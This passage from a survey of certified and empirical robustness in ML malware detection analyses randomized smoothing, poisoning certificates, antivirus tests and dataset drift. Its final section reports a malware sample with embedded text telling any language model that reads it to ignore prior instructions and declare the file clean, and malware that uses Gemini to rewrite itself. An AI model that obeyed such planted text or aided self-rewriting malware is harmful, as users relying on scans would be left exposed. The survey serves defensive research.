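Saha and colleagues tried nine attacks, including some their certificate does not cover. One attack, which moves pieces of code around the program, evaded ordinary MalConv on 89.5% of files, compared with 1% to 42% for the versions of DRSM. They suggest that this attack spreads its changes over many windows, leaving them too weak in each to change the outcome of the vote. However, they attacked the classifier that labels single windows and did not test an adaptive attacker who tries to alter every window, an attack they consider difficult but feasible. The low evasion rates outside the certificate are therefore weak evidence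 of robustness.

### Votes by copies with most of the bytes deleted

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) use a form of randomized smoothing without fixed windows. Randomized smoothing labels a file by the majority vote of a classifier over many randomly altered copies. To make each copy, they delete each byte independently with probability p and close the gaps. They train MalConv on such copies because a classifier trained on whole programs would do badly on them.

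Let μ be the share of all possible copies, weighted by their probability, that the classifier labels malicious. Now let the attacker insert r bytes anywhere in the file:

1. The random deletion removes all r inserted bytes with probability p^r.
2. When it does, what remains is a random copy of the original file, and the classifier labels it malicious with probability μ.
3. The malicious share for the altered file is therefore at least μp^r, even if every other copy votes benign.

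With p = 0.995 and μ = 0.99, the malicious share stays above one half as long as 0.99 × 0.995^r > 0.5, which holds for r up to 136. So inserting up to 136 bytes cannot change the label, whatever their positions or values.

A similar argument covers other edits. Suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes. The copies of the original in which all r of those bytes have vanished have total probability p^r, and they are equally likely to come from the altered file. At most a share 1 − μ of all copies votes benign, so the malicious share after the change is at least

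μ − 1 + p^r

Huang and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and overwrites. In the example, it certifies the file against 134 edits. An attacker who may only delete bytes would need more than 780 deletions, but malware authors can rarely delete much without breaking the program.

Nobody can compute μ exactly for a real file, because the number of possible copies doubles with each byte. Huang and colleagues estimate μ from a sample of copies and use a lower confidence bound in its place. For example, if 299 copies all vote malicious, the defender can be 95% confident that μ is at least 0.99. The calculation is sounder here than for a sample of malware files, because the defender draws the copies independently.

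The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, but a deployed detector must draw a new sample of copies for each file it receives. If a file has been altered by nearly the maximum number of bytes, the share of all its copies classified as malicious may be barely above one half, so a sample could produce either verdict. The detector can abstain when the sample is inconclusive.

### Why the certified distance is so short

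Even if every copy votes malicious, the bound requires p^r to be at least one half. For p = 0.995, this limits r to 138 bytes for any file and any classifier. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results on two collections of Windows programs: Sleipnir2, from public sources, and VTFeed, from VirusTotal. The radius is the number of edits a certificate covers.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius |
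|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

The median radius is at or just below its limit in every row, so a better classifier could hardly increase it. With this bound and a simple majority vote, the defender has to delete more bytes to get a larger radius. To cover 10,000 inserted bytes, the defender would keep only about one byte in 14,400, or about 70 bytes of a one-megabyte program, which is too few for any classifier to label programs reliably.

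Certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at 128 edits, a result that would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the detector to check exhaustively. But accuracy on VTFeed had already fallen by 12 points at a radius of 68 bytes, so the loss of accuracy may be much larger on collections other than Sleipnir2.

Whether 128 bytes matters in practice depends on the detector and the attack. Huang and colleagues note that antivirus analysts often use hand-written rules that match particular byte strings. In a sample of programs from VTFeed, 83% of the matches with one such set of rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could avoid most of those matches with a change of that size. Attacks on learned detectors are usually far larger. Suciu and colleagues appended 10,000 bytes to evade MalConv, and the smallest attack payload in Gibert and colleagues' tests was 1,024 bytes. In Huang and colleagues'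 tests, four of six published attacks produced files well outside the certifiable distance.

Random deletion still lowered the evasion rates of four of the six attacks compared with ordinary MalConv. The rate for the attack that moves code around the program fell by 20 percentage points.

Gibert and colleagues report that RS-Del does poorly against their attacks, with detection falling to 66.0% under the combined attack on MalConv. Their comparison is not a fair test of RS-Del because they deleted only 3% of the bytes, while the experiments in the table deleted 97% or more. They may have mistaken the 3% kept in one of those experiments for the share deleted.

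A defender can extend the certified radius for malware by flagging a file even when fewer than half of its altered copies are classified as malicious. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes this way, with the same overall accuracy on Sleipnir2. By their formula, a radius that large requires flagging files when only about 5% of the copies are classified as malicious. This makes it easier to alter a benign file so that it gets flagged, but few attackers want to do that.

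They also tried deleting whole machine instructions instead of single bytes. The radius is then measured in altered instructions, which can cover more bytes. This version depends on a disassembler, a tool that finds where each instruction begins, and an attacker may be able to cause it to make errors.

### A certificate for the file that arrives

As with the verified PDF detectors, a certificate for the original file does not help a defender who sees only the altered one. Voting partly solves this problem if the permitted changes are reversible. Suppose the detector labels the received file benign and proves that it would not label any file within 128 edits malicious. If an attacker made the received file from malware with at most 128 edits, the detector would also have missed the original malware, so the edits did not help the attacker.

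A defender could therefore accept files whose benign label has a certificate and send the other files labeled benign for analysis. The amount of unnecessary analysis depends on how many harmless programs lack a certificate, and with DRSM's four windows, all of them would.

### Votes over altered feature vectors

CertRob, a detector for malicious PDFs that Gao and Yan presented in 2024, smooths features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* that it applies randomized smoothing under constraints on the features and prioritizes them using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a score. Its stated aim is to resist attacks on both feature vectors and actual files. Giri and colleagues give no certified accuracy for it.

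Their own detector uses the 2,381 EMBER features of a Windows program, divided into groups of about 50. They make each altered copy of the feature vector by setting 20% of the groups to zero, then adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.3 to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. An ensemble of decision trees labels 50 such copies, and the detector returns the majority label.

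They compute a certificate in two steps. First they use a standard formula, the Wilson score interval, to find a lower bound p_lower on the share of all possible copies that would vote with the majority. Then they calculate a radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_lower)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so a p_lower of 0.84 gives a radius of about 0.3. They state that the label cannot change if the feature vector moves by less than R in ordinary straight-line distance.

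The first step accounts only for the sampling error of the vote. The second step is meant to account for the attacker, but it needs a proof that Giri and colleagues do not supply. Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the radius formula in 2019 for Gaussian noise added to every input value, but here most features in a copy receive no noise.

A counterexample shows that the claimed guarantee is false. Suppose that the classifier labels a vector benign exactly when the first feature is at least 0.1, and that this feature is 0 in a malware file. The feature stays at 0 in 92% of the copies, where it is either set to zero or receives no noise. In the other 8%, noise sometimes pushes it past 0.1, so about 97% of all copies vote malicious. With 48 malicious votes out of 50, the formula gives a radius above 0.2. If the attacker raises the feature to 0.1, it keeps that value in 72% of the copies,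 all of which vote benign. The majority label therefore changes to benign, even though a change of 0.1 is well within the supposedly certified radius.

Giri and colleagues also search for the largest σ at which the vote still has a secure majority. Each σ defines a different detector, so even a valid certificate found with one σ would not apply to a detector that uses another.

Even a correct radius in feature space would guarantee little about rewritten programs. When σ is 0.3, a unanimous vote of 50 copies gives a radius of only about 0.3. Many EMBER features are counts, and unless the defender rescales them, adding one section to a program raises the section count by 1, which already exceeds that radius. The defender would have to show that every permitted rewrite keeps the whole feature vector within the radius. Giri and colleagues report that most rewritten programs had feature vectors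 over 99% similar to the originals, but they used cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so vectors that score as nearly identical can still be far apart.

Their experiments do not fill the gap. They rewrote malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's instructions while trying to preserve its behaviour. The undefended classifier caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and 99.77% of malware in the ordinary test, so there was almost no evasion for the defence to prevent. A difference appeared only after they added random damage to the feature vectors. With 40% of the groups damaged, the undefended classifier caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. But the smoothed classifier had trained on the same kind of damage, and an attacker would not choose changes at random.

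### What the certificates cost

The table compares the methods at one or two settings each. The datasets differ, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | Change covered | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered files | Work for each file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM, 8 windows | One overwrite of up to 256 KB | 40.9% | 97.8% | One reading, in 8 parts |
| Gibert and colleagues, 512-byte windows | One overwrite of 10% of the file | 93.5% | 96.1% | One reading, in up to about 2,000 parts |
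| Gibert and colleagues, 512-byte windows | One insertion of 50% of the file's size | 85.6% | 96.1% | The same |
| RS-Del, 99.5% deleted | Any 128 byte edits | 91% | 96.5% | 1,000 to 10,000 short copies |
| Giri and colleagues | None proved | None valid | 99.8% | 50 copies of a feature vector |

Each copy in RS-Del keeps only 0.5% of the file, so classifying the copies takes less computing than classifying the whole file as many times. A thousand copies contain about five times as many bytes as the original, and ten thousand about fifty times. Gibert and colleagues consider repeated sampling too slow for real-time detection. Voting by windows avoids repeated sampling, and a classifier for 512-byte windows also takes much less computing to train than one that reads whole programs.

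Accuracy does not measure how many benign files a detector flags. About half the programs in Gibert and colleagues' dataset were benign, and their detector mislabelled 3.9% of the test files, so its false-positive rate was probably several per cent. Giri and colleagues' precision and recall imply a rate of about 0.25%. The rate can rise on new benign software. Saha and colleagues trained an ordinary MalConv that had 98.9% accuracy on one collection and flagged 12.2% of the benign programs in their newer collection.

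Requiring more malicious votes before flagging a file would reduce false alarms but also shrink the certificates. In the example with 100 windows, if a defender required 60 malicious votes, a file with 70 could lose only 10 and still be flagged. The longest overwrite covered by its certificate would fall from 380,000 bytes to 180,000. Certified accuracy is therefore hard to judge unless researchers first fix the false-positive rate at a level users would accept.

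### Votes by detectors trained on different files

Defending against poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training set, requires a different kind of vote. The 2021 survey defines training robustness to mean that a small amount of poisoning doesn't change the detector's labels for malware. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) gives each test file a certificate of this kind, a lower bound on how much an attacker must tamper with the training set to change the file's label.

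The defender assigns each training file to one of many parts, using a rule that looks only at that file, then trains a separate classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. One added file affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose a million training files are split into 1,000 parts, and 700 of the classifiers label a test file malicious. If ties count as malicious, the majority vote stays malicious after any 200 files are added, whatever they contain. The guarantee covers only 100 replaced files, because each replacement can remove a file from one part and add a new one to another.

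Two hundred files are 0.02% of this training set, and an attacker might well get that many into a collection that accepts files from the public. A guarantee covering 1%, or 10,000 added files, would need at least 20,000 parts of about 50 files each. Classifiers trained on so few files would probably be too inaccurate to agree often. The total training effort need not grow, because each file still trains only one classifier, but every test file would have to be run through all 20,000.

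*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) obtains certificates from bagging, in which each classifier trains on a random sample of the files. The argument for random deletion carries over in a simple form. If the attacker has altered r of n training files, a sample of k files contains none of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. A malicious share of μ therefore stays at least

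μ − 1 + (1 − r/n)^k

With a million training files, samples of 1,000 and μ = 0.95, the label is guaranteed not to change if up to 597 files are altered. Samples of 10,000 make better classifiers, but the guarantee then covers only 59 altered files, because each sample is more likely to include one.

These certificates assume that the attacker does not change the test file. But in a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training files that teach the detector to treat some pattern of bytes as benign, then adds that pattern to the malware. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni addressed backdoor attacks in two papers. BagFlip (2022) adds random noise to the bagged training samples and to the test file. PECAN (2023) trains classifiers on separate parts of the training set and certifies each one against changes to the test file.

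In the second approach, suppose that 700 of 1,000 classifiers label a malware file malicious, and that 650 of those have a certificate against any pattern of a stated size. Adding the pattern can change at most 50 of the 700 votes, which leaves at least 650. The detector flags the file as long as 500 malicious votes remain, so it would still do so if the attacker had also poisoned 150 parts of the training data. *FullCert* (2024) also aims to certify training and use together, with a deterministic proof.

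A combined certificate has the limits of both its parts. If the certificate for the test file covers only overwritten features, an attacker can insert a pattern elsewhere and may then need far fewer than 150 poisoned files.

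## Observations of deployed detectors and malware in circulation

Most of the attacks and proofs described so far concern detectors that researchers built or retrained themselves. An antivirus product combines a classifier with other defences, such as signatures, lists of known files and monitoring of running programs. Vendors keep the details of these products secret, so it is hard to tell how far the laboratory results apply to them.

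### What an outsider can see

A tester can submit a file to a product and read the verdict, but usually cannot see the features, the threshold or which defence raised the alarm. He et al. describe detectors that run on the user's device, on the company's servers, or on both. A verdict may therefore depend on a machine the tester cannot inspect, and may change after the first scan. Companies also retrain their detectors as new malware appears, so a later tester may be unable to repeat an experiment on the same product.

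A product's low evasion rate doesn't show that its classifier is robust, because its other defences may catch what the classifier misses. Suppose a product flags a file if any of its layers does. If the classifier misses 60% of altered malware and the other layers catch 90% of those misses, the product misses 6%, the same as a product that relies only on a classifier with a 6% miss rate. When a file does evade such a product, the classifier and every other running layer must have missed it.

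### Tests on installed products

In April 2026, *PhantomCall* tested four installed antivirus products on 5,029 Windows malware files that it had altered to evade two research detectors, and on 5,029 files altered by MalGuise. The table gives the share of files that each product missed.

| Product | PhantomCall | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Microsoft Defender | 18.3% | 15.8% |
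| Norton | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| ClamAV | 74.3% | 74.8% |

The three commercial products did far better than the research detectors, which the best version of PhantomCall had evaded on 85% to 100% of files. The paper attributes this partly to behavioural analysis, but the scans were static. A simpler explanation is that the malware dated from 2025 and the products had signatures from April 2026. The attack leaves nearly all of the original program in place, so a signature that matched the original might still match the modified copy. ClamAV, which the paper describes as relying on signatures alone, did much worse, apparently because the attack broke many of the byte patterns it looks for.

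The comparison includes no scans of the unaltered files, so the products might have missed some of this malware anyway. More importantly, neither attack was designed to evade these products. *PhantomCall* describes the limited success against antivirus software as a fundamental property of this class of attack, but the experiment cannot establish that because nobody tried to adapt the attack to Bitdefender or Norton.

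Attacks aimed at a product can succeed much more often. MAB-Malware, which learns by trial and reward which changes to make, had evasion rates of 74.4% and 97.7% against two research detectors and 48.3% against commercial antivirus software, according to *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025). *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) relays results for two attacks on the same two commercial products. GAMMA, which inserts content from benign programs, evaded them on 17.3% and 14.9% of files, while MalwareTotal, which can make many more kinds of change, succeeded on 92.6% and 98.5%. These figures come from MalwareTotal's own developers, but they suggest that an evasion rate of about 15% may reflect a weak attack more than a strong product.

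Commercial products have sometimes been easier to evade than research models. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) reports that small changes to 1,000 malicious files got between 13% and 78% of them past four antivirus products. Only 20 files evaded MalConv, and 3 evaded a model based on short byte sequences. The changes suited the products' weaknesses, whereas later attacks on MalConv exploited its gradient.

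*Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no engine flags them. This is a black-box attack with feedback by people who can change the source code.

### Scans by many engines

Researchers often use VirusTotal instead of installing products, because one upload returns verdicts from about 70 engines. Crawford, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining*, submitted 200 files that MAB-Malware had altered to evade MalConv or a detector based on EMBER features. They calculated that a random group of five of the 67 engines would include at least one that flagged the file about 95% of the time, rising to 99.5% for groups of ten.

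These figures describe groups of engines, and a typical single engine did much worse. If the same number of engines had flagged each file, a 95% success rate for groups of five would mean that about 29 of the 67 engines flagged each one. Larger groups also raise more false alarms. If each of ten engines wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, and their errors were independent, the group would flag almost 10% of those files. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it, and they did not check the quality of the altered files. They point out that an attack designed to evade many engines at once could change the result significantly.

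*ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compared the verdicts of 64 engines on original and altered malware for small connected devices such as cameras and routers. Packing the files reduced one engine's detection rate from 99.5% to about 35%, and appending bytes reduced another's from 80.6% to 4.0%. A third engine detected 99.7% of the malware whether or not it was packed or had bytes appended.

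23 of the 64 engines detected almost none of the malware before anyone altered it, perhaps because their makers had not set them up for this type of file. An average over all 64 would mix these failures with those caused by the alterations, so each engine needs its own baseline.

The largest of these studies is also hard to interpret as a test of products. Košťál and Jureček used six configurations of attack software to make 44,347 altered files from labelled malware families and 33,596 from labelled malware types, then obtained VirusTotal verdicts for a subset. Most of the ten engines they selected from leading products resisted the attacks well, while some other engines were highly vulnerable. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still worked, so some apparent evasions may be broken programs.

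They also warn that engines on VirusTotal may run with different settings from the products people install, for example without cloud-based analysis of behaviour. An engine that misses a file on VirusTotal might catch it on a customer's machine when the file starts to run. An engine could also detect more on VirusTotal than on customers' machines if the company uses more aggressive settings there than its customers would tolerate. Abusnaina and colleagues note that VirusTotal says its service is not meant for comparing engines.

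### Public contests

In evasion contests, different people build and attack the defences. In the first Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, in 2019, contestants had full access to three detectors and had to get 50 malware files past them. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* reports that an ESET executive scored 133 out of 150, although the organisers had not yet confirmed the scores. Microsoft's *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020) states that several contestants found ways to bypass all three models completely.

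The 2020 contest let entrants submit defences too. The winning defence, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), combined several classifiers with a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. An attacking team still got past all three models. According to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*, the team encoded the original program, added unused imports, and switched to another encoding when the first did not defeat every model. Mosquera's *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* reports second place in both attack and defence in 2021, with a defence that also combined several methods.

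The contests are good evidence that skilled people can evade static classifiers, including some that other contestants had hardened. The first contest used only 50 malware files, so they give little indication of how often an attack would succeed on malware in general. They also tested classifiers without the other components of a security product. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, an organiser's account from 2019, mentions that researchers had recently bypassed CylancePROTECT, a commercial product based on machine learning. Elastic concluded that attackers can get around any single component with enough work, so products need several.

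### Antivirus laboratories

Independent laboratories test complete products, usually with every layer of protection switched on. AV-TEST, whose ratings Košťál and Jureček used to choose their ten leading engines, scores consumer products on protection against current malware, slowing of the computer and false alarms. These scores are closer to what a customer wants to know than the results of a VirusTotal scan, because the complete product can block a download, recognise a file or stop a program after it starts.

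The standard protection scores come from exposing every product to the same malware. Nobody searches for changes to the malware that would defeat a particular product, so the scores do not measure resistance to adaptive attacks. AV-Comparatives, another laboratory, also runs a test with targeted attacks that its staff prepare. That test is more demanding, but its attacks are fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps changing an attack until a given product fails. A high laboratory score is evidence that a product detects the malware in the test and similar malware in circulation, but it does not bound robust risk.

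### Why detectors get worse without an attack

Drift can reduce a detector's performance even if no malware author has heard of it. Suppose a detector misses 5% of malware from families it trained on and 60% of malware from new families. If new families make up 5% of the malware it meets, it misses

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%

If their share rises to half, it misses 32.5%. The detector and its performance on each group are unchanged, but the mixture has changed, so a bound that assumed independent draws from the old mixture no longer applies. Benign software changes too, for instance when developers adopt a new tool or system function, and this can raise the false-positive rate.

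In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how the dates of training and test apps affect a detector's score, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When they mixed the three years at random, as many earlier papers had done, detectors could learn from apps newer than the ones they were tested on. Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91, and MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, had 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

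Randomly splitting samples between training and test sets, regardless of date, inflates scores because malware comes in families. If a family first appeared in 2016, some of its members probably end up in the training set and help the detector recognise those in the test set. A deployed detector has no such examples when the family first appears. Pendlebury and colleagues also warn against taking benign apps and malware from different periods, since a classifier might then learn to tell old apps from new ones.

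A high share of malware in the test set can hide drift. When 90% of both the training and test apps were malware, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, but a detector that flags every app would score about 0.95 at that share. At a more realistic 10%, it would score only 0.18.

The decline is smaller in some newer tests on Windows programs. *AsmRAG* (2026) divides its test files into four periods and reports that the F1 score of a detector based on EMBER features fell from 0.948 in mid-2023 to 0.905 in the second half of 2024. The score of its own detector, which looks up similar pieces of code, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. These figures do not show that Windows detectors age more slowly than Android ones, because the two studies used different features, files and time spans.

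Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, finds that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time. Retraining on ordinary files also does little against deliberate evasion. In the three-year test by McFadden and colleagues, it only reduced the white-box attack's average success rate from 99.9% to 98.2%. They conclude that adapting to drift and resisting attacks are largely separate tasks.

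He and colleagues found that programs designed to detect drift also flagged a high share of adversarial malware, probably because the alterations make files look unusual. Drift in the field can also result from deliberate evasion. When malware authors revise a program until scanners miss it, the result appears in later data as a new kind of malware, and analysts may not be able to tell from the files alone why it changed.

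### Malware that every engine missed at first

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It includes a challenge set for studying evasive malware in circulation, made up of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine flagged at first. When each file was scanned again at least 30 days later, at least five engines with no known links to one another flagged it.

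Joyce and colleagues trained a standard detector on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files and tested it on the remaining 12. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the detector can catch most malware with few false alarms among its alerts. The score depends on the share of malware in the test set, so the table includes that share, which is roughly the score random guessing would get.

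| Malware tested | Malware files | Share of test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The fall from 0.997 to 0.572 exaggerates the difficulty of the challenge set, because malware made up half of the ordinary test but only 2% of this one. The test on new families is a fairer comparison. Malware was even rarer in that test, yet the detector did much better, so the challenge files were hard for some reason besides their rarity.

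Drift probably isn't the whole reason either, because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks, so many appeared during the training period. The new detector had trouble with many of the files that had escaped the commercial engines, which suggests that these files share properties that make them hard to detect. But nobody has shown that malware writers altered them to evade machine learning. Some may simply have been new, or may have hidden their contents in ways that defeat many kinds of analysis.

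The dataset cannot show how often malware evades every engine. Joyce and colleagues filled the main sets with a fixed number of files per week and collected the challenge files separately, so dividing the number of challenge files by the number of files in the main sets would not give an evasion rate. The dataset also lacks malware that nobody uploaded to VirusTotal.

Malware that stayed undetected is a more serious problem, because the labelling rule treats a file as benign if no engine flags it on the later scan. The most successful evasions could therefore be labelled benign in the training and test sets, and detecting them would count as a false alarm. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilise, so a scan after one to three months may be too early for some files. Joyce and colleagues also discarded files they could not clearly label,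 which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

### Malware that addresses or uses language models

In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported a malware sample containing text meant to make any language model reading the file ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The sample looked unfinished, and the text did not work on the models Check Point tried.

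For an ordinary classifier, such text is just another insertion, and existing manipulation sets often include insertions. A product that uses a language model to reach a verdict needs a broader test, because the effect depends on the text's meaning as well as its length. A certificate for a byte classifier would not cover the language model unless the proof included it.

Google's threat intelligence group described two further cases in November 2025. PROMPTFLUX is a script designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged that the script was still under development, with no demonstrated ability to compromise a victim's machine. PROMPTSTEAL was already in use, and Google attributed it to Russian government hackers operating against Ukraine. It used a language model to generate commands, then ran them to collect information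 and documents from infected computers.

These reports establish that such malware exists and that hackers used it in a real operation in one case. They do not show that it is common or that it evades detectors more often than other malware. A language model that rewrites code can combine many kinds of change, so a defender can't easily list its possible outputs in advance. Some of those outputs will fail to run, which limits the attacker but doesn't make the working ones easier to list.

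PROMPTSTEAL creates a different problem because it gets its commands from a language model while running, so a static detector can't find them in the file. The detector can still look for the request to the model, and a product that monitors running programs can examine the commands. But the usual definition of a manipulation set requires the altered file to do what the original did, and a program that works this way may not do the same thing twice.
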